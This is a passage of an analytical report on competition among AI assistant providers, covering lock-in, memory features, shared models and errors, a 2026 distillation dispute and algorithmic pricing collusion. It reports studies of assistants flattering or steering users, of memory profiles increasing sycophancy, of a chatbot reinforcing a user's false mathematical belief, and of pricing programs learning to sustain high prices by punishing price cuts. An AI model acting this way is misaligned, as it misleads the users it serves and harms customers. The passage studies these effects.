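*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys how switching costs affect ordinary markets. A firm can charge more once its customers are locked in, so firms compete hard for customers who haven't yet chosen, with introductory offers and price wars. In the simplest case, the early discounts offset the higher prices later, but Farrell and Klemperer judge that switching costs more often weaken competition, partly because firms become reluctant to compete for one another's existing customers.

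An AI provider might first attract users with a generous free plan or with flattery. Unlike a discount, which at least compensates people for a later price rise, flattery doesn't compensate them for being steered later, and it may already have done some harm.

The running example shows both halves of the pattern. A provider's lean is δ = (cb + k)/(1 − b), where b is its influence on users and k is its reward for being pushier than its rivals. Suppose that c = 1 and there are five providers. Suppose also that people who can move freely use all five, while people who are locked in use only one, which has the whole influence of 0.5, and that newcomers stay three times as long as people who can move freely, which triples the reward for winning them.

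| Users | b | k | Lean, δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to move, and prefer a pushier assistant | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Free to move, and dislike a pushier assistant | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Newcomers who prefer a pushier assistant and will stay | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Locked in, with either preference | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Lock-in does the most harm to users who dislike being pushed, because leaving is their only protection. For users who like being pushed, lock-in is worse than free switching when k is below 0.8 and better when k is above 0.8. Even when it is better for them, lock-in makes providers compete harder for new users. A provider that offers everyone the same model has to compromise between new and existing users, but one that remembers its users can tell the two groups apart and treat them differently.

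### How many people use several assistants

In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82.4% of the 170 people who gave complete answers had actively used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 52.9% had used at least three. The researchers infer from this that switching costs are negligible, but they didn't measure those costs directly. Someone who tried a rival for only a week could also count as a user of both. The researchers recruited people in late 2025 through Reddit forums about AI and through professional networks, and about 80% of respondents used AI daily.

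Phone data give a much lower figure. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Apptopia that about 20% of AI users use at least two AI apps, and that the number is growing. The estimate leaves out people who use one assistant in an app and another in a browser, so the true share for the general public is probably somewhat higher.

The overlap in users also varies by provider. Salience, a marketing agency, cites figures from the web-traffic firm Similarweb of 494 million people using ChatGPT, 310 million using Gemini and 86 million using Claude, with 29 million using all three. Those 29 million are a third of Claude's users but 6% of ChatGPT's. A small provider's users mostly know what else is available, while many of the largest provider's users may not.

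The best evidence on paying customers comes from bank card transactions by 174 million US consumers, which Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) examined in *Competition in Generative AI*. They found that only 20–45% of a major provider's subscribers were still paying a year later, a smaller share than for many other subscription products. The providers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. Switching rose around major model releases. Egan and colleagues also estimated a demand model, in which customers care a lot about price and much less about which company they buy from.

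This is good evidence that subscriptions don't lock people in, but weaker evidence about influence. Only 2.9% of US consumers paid for one of these services in April 2026. Someone who stops paying can keep using the free version of the same assistant, so its provider keeps both the influence and the data. Customers who switch when a better model comes out are responding to its capabilities, which needn't make providers more careful about steering users.

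People sometimes leave for other reasons. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* cites a spike in people uninstalling ChatGPT after OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the US Department of Defense. That agreement was front-page news, whereas most people in the experiment with sponsored books never noticed that the chatbot was promoting anything.

There are also signs that users are moving between assistants less. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services, though still common, had declined as each provider's product came to do more. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of new users still visiting Claude's website after six months rose from 25% to 45%. Neither trend proves lock-in, since people also stay with a product because it has improved. But if fewer people divide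 their time between assistants, each provider has a larger share of the influence over its own users, as in the last row of the table.

### Why ChatGPT's share is 46% or 81%

ChatGPT's share of unique users across apps and websites fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026). Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that by the end of May it was 46.4%, against 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. ChatGPT's share of sessions was much higher. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of about 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September, while no rival reached 10%.

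Most of the gap arises because one share is based on people and the other on sessions. Suppose 100 people each open ChatGPT 40 times a month, and 60 of them also open Gemini five times. If those 60 people are counted once for each service, ChatGPT has 62.5% of users (100 of 160) but 93% of sessions (4,000 of 4,300). Sensor Tower's published user numbers (1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude) are consistent with the same method, which apparently counts someone who uses all three services three times.

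ChatGPT's share of AI use looks larger when phone apps are counted. On websites alone, its share of visits fell from about 76% in June 2025 to roughly 53% in May 2026, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*. Graphite's 81% estimate uses data from the same company but includes apps, so much of the difference must come from them. An earlier edition of Graphite's research, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, found that 83% of AI use worldwide took place in apps. The 53% and 81% figures cover different months, however, and ChatGPT's sessions began growing again in July. Web visits and app sessions also aren't quite the same unit, since a visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, while an app session is a period of actual use. Graphite could check Similarweb's web figures against real sites' records, but not its app figures. Graphite's chief executive, who wrote the research, also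 acknowledges a financial interest in AI use being large.

Both user and session counts bear on influence, because the first shows how many people have an alternative available and the second shows which assistant they actually talk to. Dividing Graphite's sessions by Sensor Tower's users gives roughly 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user, and at most 16 for each user of Gemini or Claude. The figures come from different sources and dates, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many people who use several assistants have one main assistant and use the others occasionally.

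### What memory does, and what a user leaves behind

A memory feature usually extracts details from a user's conversations, such as a job, an allergy or a preference for short answers, and stores them as text. In later conversations, it gives the model the relevant details along with the user's new message. Memory changes one user's replies straight away without changing the model, whereas retraining changes the model and therefore everyone's replies at the next release.

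ChatGPT keeps a list of saved memories that users can read and delete. Since April 2025 it has also drawn on past conversations, and users can't see everything it takes from those conversations.

In Awan and colleagues' survey, long-term memory was the second most wished-for feature, with 19 of 159 answers. Each useful detail an assistant stores also makes a rival a slightly worse alternative, because the rival has to start from nothing.

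Users can take some of their stored data with them when they switch. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their conversations, and Google Takeout does the same for Gemini. Anthropic also lets users bring memories into Claude by asking the old assistant to write out its stored memories and pasting the answer into Claude. This is hard to block because the old provider doesn't have to build anything, but the user gets only what the old assistant writes out.

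A list of memories that a user takes to a new provider would not include the Google search history that Gemini can use, or the Facebook and Instagram activity that Meta's assistant uses, so the old provider keeps that advantage. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) suggests that because people see chatbots as interchangeable, integration with other products may help decide which companies keep their customers.

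### Memory makes many models more agreeable

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 US students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. They asked it whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. MIT publicised the experiment in a news item, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026).

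Five models responded to ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts by people the forum judged to have behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
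|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a far larger effect than the full conversations. Jain and colleagues think the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the profile's contents. Two other results support this. How accurately a model judged a student's personality made no significant difference to how much it agreed with the student, and unrelated conversations with no details about the student also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. A model can use a profile without becoming more sycophantic on this test, as GPT-5.1 did.

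In political explanations, by contrast, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini described policies in ways closer to students' own views only when they could infer those views accurately from the conversations. So a model may need little more than an instruction to be personal to agree with a user, but it has to know the user to tailor an argument to their politics.

The study was small, all its participants were students, and it used a simple memory method because companies don't give outside researchers access to their own. But other studies have found the same tendency with different methods. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found more sycophancy than when the models read the earlier chat directly. The step that extracts memories accounted for a substantial part of the increase. This may be because a summary keeps a person's opinions and drops the discussion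 in which someone questioned them. In *OP-Bench* (2026), turning memory on made replies more deferential for every type of user tested, but the prompt had also told the model to act as the user's friend.

People reasonably expect advice to reflect their circumstances, so memory's influence on answers is not always a fault. *PersistBench* (2026) treats that influence as sycophancy when a question calls for a neutral, factual answer and a stored belief or trait sways the answer despite having no bearing on what is true.

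Memory can make it harder for users to switch to a competing provider and also make the assistant flatter them and agree with them more. A provider that adds memory can get the second effect without anyone having chosen it.

### Attachment to one model

Some people don't want to leave because they are attached to a particular model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users protested so strongly that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

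Before the model's retirement, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but most users couldn't choose it because they didn't pay. If one user in twenty paid, that 0.1% would be 2% of those who could choose it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.1% of that is about 800,000 people.

This lock-in differs from the kind memory creates. A user can copy a list of facts to a rival but can't copy GPT-4o, because OpenAI never released it for others to run. Users are attached to the model rather than the company, so retiring the model may free them to go elsewhere. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o despite having a commercial reason to keep it available.

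Attachment doesn't depend on memory either, since the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial had none. First impressions may also matter. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another rated it 2.82. The second group may have been harder to please, since they had already looked for an alternative.

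### What European law requires

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, machine-readable format, and to pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly where technically feasible. The right applies to data that a company processes by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. It covers all industries, so it applies to AI assistants used by people in the EU.

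The right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR probably doesn't cover everything an assistant remembers. It applies to data the user has "provided", which, under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, includes what a company observes as someone uses a service but not what it infers from those data. A user's messages are therefore covered, but a note that the user is anxious about money and responds well to reassurance probably isn't if the model inferred it. The user can ask to see such a note under the separate right of access, but that right doesn't let them have it sent to a rival. Article 20 also doesn't require the rival to accept transferred data in any useful form.

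The Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms. It requires companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers to let users transfer their data for free, continuously and in real time, including both the data they supply and the data their activity generates. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but the duty applies only to services the Commission has named. Its first designations, in September 2023, included no AI chatbot.

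### Whether memory should travel with the user

The case for portable memory is that it lowers s, so a candid assistant can compete for people who have spent years with a flattering one, and the old provider has less room to make its service worse. Portable memory also makes second opinions more useful, because a user can put the same question to two assistants that have the same facts. Similarly, Farrell and Klemperer think firms in ordinary markets make their products incompatible too often, since lock-in is profitable even when it is wasteful.

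An imported profile that helps a new assistant be useful could also help it manipulate the user. Williams and colleagues' model had to find cues in conversation to recognise susceptible users, but an imported profile could supply such cues before the first message. If providers compete hardest for new users, the assistant would also have the profile when the incentive to please the user is strongest.

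Jain and colleagues' experiment resembles such a transfer. The students had talked only to an OpenAI model, yet profiles drawn from those conversations made Google's and Anthropic's models much more agreeable. This can happen even if the new provider has no bad intentions. A profile may also record beliefs that the old assistant encouraged. Hill and Freedman (2025) reported in *The New York Times* on a man who became convinced, over 300 hours with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. He finally put the claim to Gemini, which had no record of those conversations and told him it was almost certainly false. Gemini might have answered differently if he had first imported a profile describing him as the discoverer of an important formula.

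On balance, portable memory should help reduce influence that users notice and dislike, because providers know those users can leave more easily. It does much less to reduce influence they enjoy, and may carry that influence to the next provider. Most of the danger comes from a model's guesses about someone's character and from the beliefs it has stored. Users can leave these behind and keep most of the convenience by moving only plain facts, such as allergies, projects and preferred formats, after reading them. European law makes a similar distinction, covering what people provide but excluding much of what a model infers. However, a new provider can make the same inferences again from the messages the law covers.

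## Whether providers influence users independently: shared models and shared errors

Switching providers does a user little good if the rivals influence people in the same way. The number of firms can then overstate how much choice users have. This problem is usually called algorithmic monoculture, in which many providers rely on the same or closely related models and so make similar errors and influence users in similar ways.

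In the running example, five independent providers have a total influence B of 0.5. Each leans by only 0.11, and users make 2.11 requests a day. Suppose instead that all five rent one base model and don't change its lean, and that the model's developer profits from use just as a provider does. The developer then has the whole influence B, so it chooses the monopoly's lean of 1, and users make three requests a day even if they switch between these providers.

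A shared lean may come from the base model's training data without anyone choosing it, in which case it could be any size. If all five providers lean by d, users make 2 + d requests a day, compared with 2 + 0.2d if only one provider does.

### How a better shared model can make everyone worse off

Providers often have good reason to use the same model, because it is the best one available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can lead to worse outcomes. In their model, two firms hire one person each. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate available.

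A small case with illustrative numbers shows the problem. There are three candidates, of whom two are suitable and one isn't.

| Ranking | Unsuitable candidate ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Shared algorithm | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The algorithm is better, since it puts the unsuitable candidate first only half as often and last just as often. These are the chances of a bad hire:

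| Firms' choices | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 24% | 24% | 48% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 its own ranking | 17% | 25.75% | 42.75% |
| Both use the algorithm | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Firm 1 gains by switching to the algorithm, and firm 2 then gains by following. Both end up worse off than when they started.

A shared ranking does its damage at the second hire. The firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, who is unsuitable 40% of the time, while its own evaluators would have given an independent opinion and been wrong only 31.5% of the time. But a firm doesn't know in advance whether it will hire first, and the algorithm's 10-point advantage for the first hire outweighs its 8.5-point disadvantage for the second.

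Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

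The loss may be small, as it is here. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there doesn't seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere. But a person who asks a second assistant to check the first is relying on it for an independent opinion, which it can't give if both use the same model.

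### Shared errors

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how often every system fails the same people. It compared the observed rate with the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For instance, if three systems each fail 10% of people, independence would leave 0.1% failed by all three, so an observed 2% would be twenty times the expected rate. Training systems on the same data reliably made these shared failures worse. Building them on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the developers adapted it.

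*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

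Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so the number of companies is a poor guide to how varied their models' errors are. More accurate models also agreed more. The regression for the first leaderboard predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would pick the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

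They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had judged independently, the share would have been 0.3%.

Some wrong answers are common to most models, though, so agreement on them doesn't prove that two models are related. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often each pair would fail together, and counted only the excess over that estimate. The excess was about 0.14 on a scale with a maximum of 1. It was no smaller for pairs whose answers to open-ended questions differed most in meaning, so two assistants can give different-sounding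 advice and still fail together.

The excess was about half as large for the pairs of models with the least similar writing (0.086) as for the pairs with the most similar writing (0.167). Similarity was measured by how much one model's text helped a program compress the other's. This correction is useful for choosing two models to check each other, but it understates a lean that the whole market shares, because it subtracts whatever all the models have in common.

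*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast 568 events. Spiro interprets this as the models behaving like a single forecaster with some noise. However, all three models' errors are measured against the same outcomes, and this alone produces a high correlation. If half the events happened, two forecasters whose guesses varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points would have errors that correlated at 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

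Spiro found no sign that this bias had reached people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and these forecasters had little reason to defer to the models, which were much less accurate than they were.

### Similar answers to open questions

Much of what people ask an assistant has no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, collected 50 answers from each model to each request, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In the main set of 25 models, average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

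*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores are less alarming than they look. Two answers to the same request usually share a subject and a format, so answers that expressed different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, Jiang and colleagues' threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so shared subject and format explain only part of the similarity. In the paper's own test, 15 models from three companies produced 750 metaphors for time, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river.

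Neither study shows how similar people's answers would have been. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett that compared language models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

Similarity between models matters more in commercial advice than in something harmless like a shared fondness for rivers, and it is harder to see. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI recommended different brands but left out the same ones. A shopper who consulted both would see two different lists and might take them for independent advice, without learning which brands both left out.

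### Shared sycophancy and political lean

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of a shared pull on users. It tested 106 models from more than 20 companies on 20 personal decisions between two reasonable options, such as what to call a cat. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether one option was better. Saying that the user had already settled on that option raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh tested both options in every decision, so a model's own preference between them can't explain the result.

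The models' responses varied more when the user sought agreement by ending with "right?". Compared with a neutral question, this ending made GPT-5.6-Luna agree 28 percentage points less often and DeepSeek's two V4 models agree 4 and 11 points more often. When the user claimed to have decided, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 48 points more often than with a neutral question. How similar two providers seem can therefore depend on the wording of the test.

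How sycophantic a model appears can also depend on how researchers access it. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) compared the public chat products of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with the programming interfaces that most researchers use. The chat products were generally more sycophantic. An exception was that DeepSeek told both parties to the same dispute that they weren't at fault in 43% of cases in its chat product and 82.3% through the programming interface. Chat products often add instructions and safety systems to a model, so a provider may be able to change an inherited tendency a good deal without retraining.

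Many models also share a political lean. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models act out 20 political situations, such as a dispute over a union at work, and had other models score the responses from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. The scale is skewed, because the scoring models gave a deliberately balanced response 15.5. Relative to that score, the seven lean left by about 9 to 23 points, and Grok leans right by about 23. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions, found that the larger models it tested mostly leaned towards the libertarian left.

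This lean may not carry over to practical choices. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire for Swiss voters, and their answers agreed most with politicians on the left. When the models voted on actual Swiss referendums, they agreed most with the centrist parties. So a user who asks about a particular law might be pushed to the left less than the questionnaires suggest, though perhaps every provider would push them towards the centre in a similar way.

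### Where the similarity comes from

Some models are alike because one was built from the other or both were built from a third. On the larger leaderboard in Kim and colleagues' study, sharing a base architecture raised two models' agreement on errors by about 8 points.

Separately built models also learn from much the same public text. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models to pick any word, and 27 of them chose "serendipity" at least once in four tries. In other languages, the models favored different words, such as "cat" in Japanese and "peace" in Hebrew, which suggests that the shared default comes from the text available in each language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and similarly found that changing the language of the question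 altered their positions more than any other change to the prompt did.

Companies also use similar methods to train models on people's ratings. Parikh's study of sycophancy included four openly documented models with copies saved at different stages of training. In all four, the later stages, which teach a model how to respond to users, increased its agreement with a user's stated preference. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect rose from 19 to 42 points when the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Firms with no model or data in common could develop the same tendency because the people who rate their answers like being agreed with, and switching to a different base model wouldn't remove it.

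Users also carry habits from one provider's assistant into the data that another provider trains on. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adopt some of an assistant's style while the assistant learns from what they write. In the model, whether the writers all converge on one style depends on whether their assistant is shared or personalised, and on whether it keeps learning from them.

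### Distillation and the dispute of 2026

A provider can also copy a rival's model directly by distillation, training its own model on the rival's outputs. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

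According to the agencies, DeepSeek had run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. They said Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies alleged that the companies disguised their requests by using fraudulent accounts and intermediaries, and that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they built models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but didn't accuse it of directing them. Axios reported a similar White House accusation from April in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

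China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common, neutral technique and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson who had not read the reports, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The six companies did not respond to requests for comment.

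The two governments disagree about legality and scale, but both describe companies that train on one another's models. How much this spreads a model's influence on users depends on what the companies copy. Several of the US allegations concern reasoning and coding, which probably reveal little about how a model responds to users. That fits Parikh's results, in which Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when a user added "right?", while DeepSeek's latest models agreed slightly more often. If DeepSeek did distil Claude, it doesn't seem to have acquired this trait. A company that trained on everyday conversations could copy more of how the other model responds to users.

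### How much difference users need

Providers' models differ in how sycophantic they are. In *SWAY* (2026), three Claude models scored about 0.2 for sycophancy when a user stated a view on a personal dispute with moderate confidence, compared with 0.42 for Gemma and more than 0.6 for Llama and Mistral. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that, under pressure to drop a correct answer, a Llama model often gave way in every language, a Qwen model mainly in English, and a GPT model only about a fifth of the time.

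The models also differ in style. Parikh's low-cost tests included arguments in which a user insisted on something false or asked for something improper. Google's models cited their own rules about three times as often as the average model, Anthropic's tended to name the user's feelings and offer an alternative, and OpenAI's gave fewer warnings. In a separate test, users insisted on a claim that a software project's documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex went along with the claim without pointing out the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did.

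A user who wants to escape a particular influence needs only one good assistant without it. In the running example, if four of five providers lean by 1 and the fifth doesn't, a user who moves entirely to the fifth goes from three requests a day to two, while one who keeps using all five equally drops only to 2.8.

Comparing several assistants requires more independence. Suppose each provider's lean is the sum of a part that all providers share and a part of its own, both as likely to point one way as the other. If r is the shared part's fraction of the variance, then averaging the advice of n assistants reduces the lean only as much as averaging

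n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

fully independent ones would.

| Shared fraction, r | Five assistants are worth | Twenty assistants are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Twenty assistants that share half their variation are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Adding one provider that differs from the rest therefore increases independence more than adding many similar ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) suggests that some providers do differ in this way. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12.

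The theory in which rival biases cancel also requires providers to differ, since some weighted mix of them has to match the user. On Khetan and Khetan's political scale, a mix of about 24% Claude and 76% Grok averages zero. If the balanced response marks the true centre, the mix should be about 71% Claude. Without Grok, no mix of the tested models would reach either point. Even when a mix is balanced on average, every provider can lean the same way on one issue, and a user who cares about that issue would have no provider without that lean to switch to.

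## Whether independently trained systems learn to coordinate

Providers that share no models or data could still steer users in the same way if their systems learn to adapt to one another. Economists call this tacit coordination, in which rivals behave as if they had an agreement without having made one. Nearly all the evidence on whether learning systems do this is about prices.

Fear of retaliation can keep prices high. In the market that most of these experiments simulate, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Each earns 0.22 per period at the competitive price of 1.47, and 0.34 at 1.92, the price a monopolist would set for both products. If both charge 1.92, either can earn 0.41 by cutting its price to 1.66. But if both then charge the competitive price for even one period, the seller that made the cut loses 0.11, more than the 0.07 it gained. A seller that expects this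 has no reason to undercut its rival, so the two can sustain the higher price without communicating.

### How pricing programs learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests whether simple learning programs learn to coordinate by trial and error. In each period, two programs each choose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The programs start with no information about how customers respond.

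Both use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every price in every situation. A situation here is the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table has 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best value in the next situation).

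Suppose undercutting earns 0.41 now but leads to a situation worth only 5, because the rival responds with low prices. Keeping the price high earns 0.34 and leads to a situation worth 6.7. Repeated updates then pull the value of undercutting towards 5.16 and the value of keeping the price high towards 6.7. The programs discover such differences by trying random prices, often at first and less over time.

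Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 of these markets for each combination of settings, usually until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. In the main case, the programs captured 85% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Across a wide range of learning and exploration settings, they captured between 70% and 90%.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically responded by charging about 1.54. The first program, now free to choose again, also charged a low price. In most cases, both were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's total profit in more than 95% of cases. If the forced cut was small, both programs went on to charge even less. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign of punishment, since a system simply returning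 to its resting point would not be expected to overshoot.

Programs with no memory of past prices earned close to competitive profits, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits. Lowering that weight from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the share of the gap captured to 16%, and the coarse set of available prices could account for most of that 16%. Myopic training should therefore make this kind of coordination less likely, because it does not reward avoiding later retaliation.

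### Whether the programs really deter undercutting

High prices could also mean that the programs have failed to learn the best reply to each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a forced price cut produced the same fall and recovery. The researchers then switched off learning to find out what else would produce this pattern.

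When one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival, the rival lowered its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices eventually returned to the same resting point from every possible combination, so they would have recovered from any disturbance. The programs also did badly against a partner that kept its price high until someone undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% had undercut it.

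Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most a program could earn against its partner's fixed strategy. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best long-run plan would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, as in the original study, the figure was still 10.4%. The programs' high prices lasted partly because they stopped experimenting before they found these plans. Customers pay just as much whatever the reason, but a competitor that can work out a better strategy could disrupt such prices more easily.

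Coordination also depended on the partner. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had tried this earlier but let the programs keep learning. The share of the profit gap captured fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) argues that training a program against itself produces strategies that work against many opponents, which would let firms avoid slow learning in a live market. The experiments with new partners suggest that strategies learned in pairs don't always work against other opponents.

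Other conditions matter too:

- **Time.** With middling settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods to settle, although profits began to rise much earlier.
- **Number of firms.** The share of the profit gap captured fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.
- **Choice of prices.** With 100 possible prices instead of 15, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found prices only 24% of the way to the monopoly level after two million periods. Calvano and colleagues, who trained their programs until they settled, still found 70% of the profit gap.
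- **Choice of algorithm.** *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) proves that certain learning algorithms won't learn to collude. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), programs with different settings rarely all earned more than competitive profits.
- **Timing and information.** *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change prices at different times, the result depends strongly on what information their algorithms use.

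More advanced programs don't necessarily remove the problem. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learners, which use neural networks, punished price cuts more consistently than the Q-learning programs Calvano and colleagues studied. However, the study left out runs in which the price cut it tested was profitable, so its sample favours successful deterrence.

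### Evidence from German petrol stations

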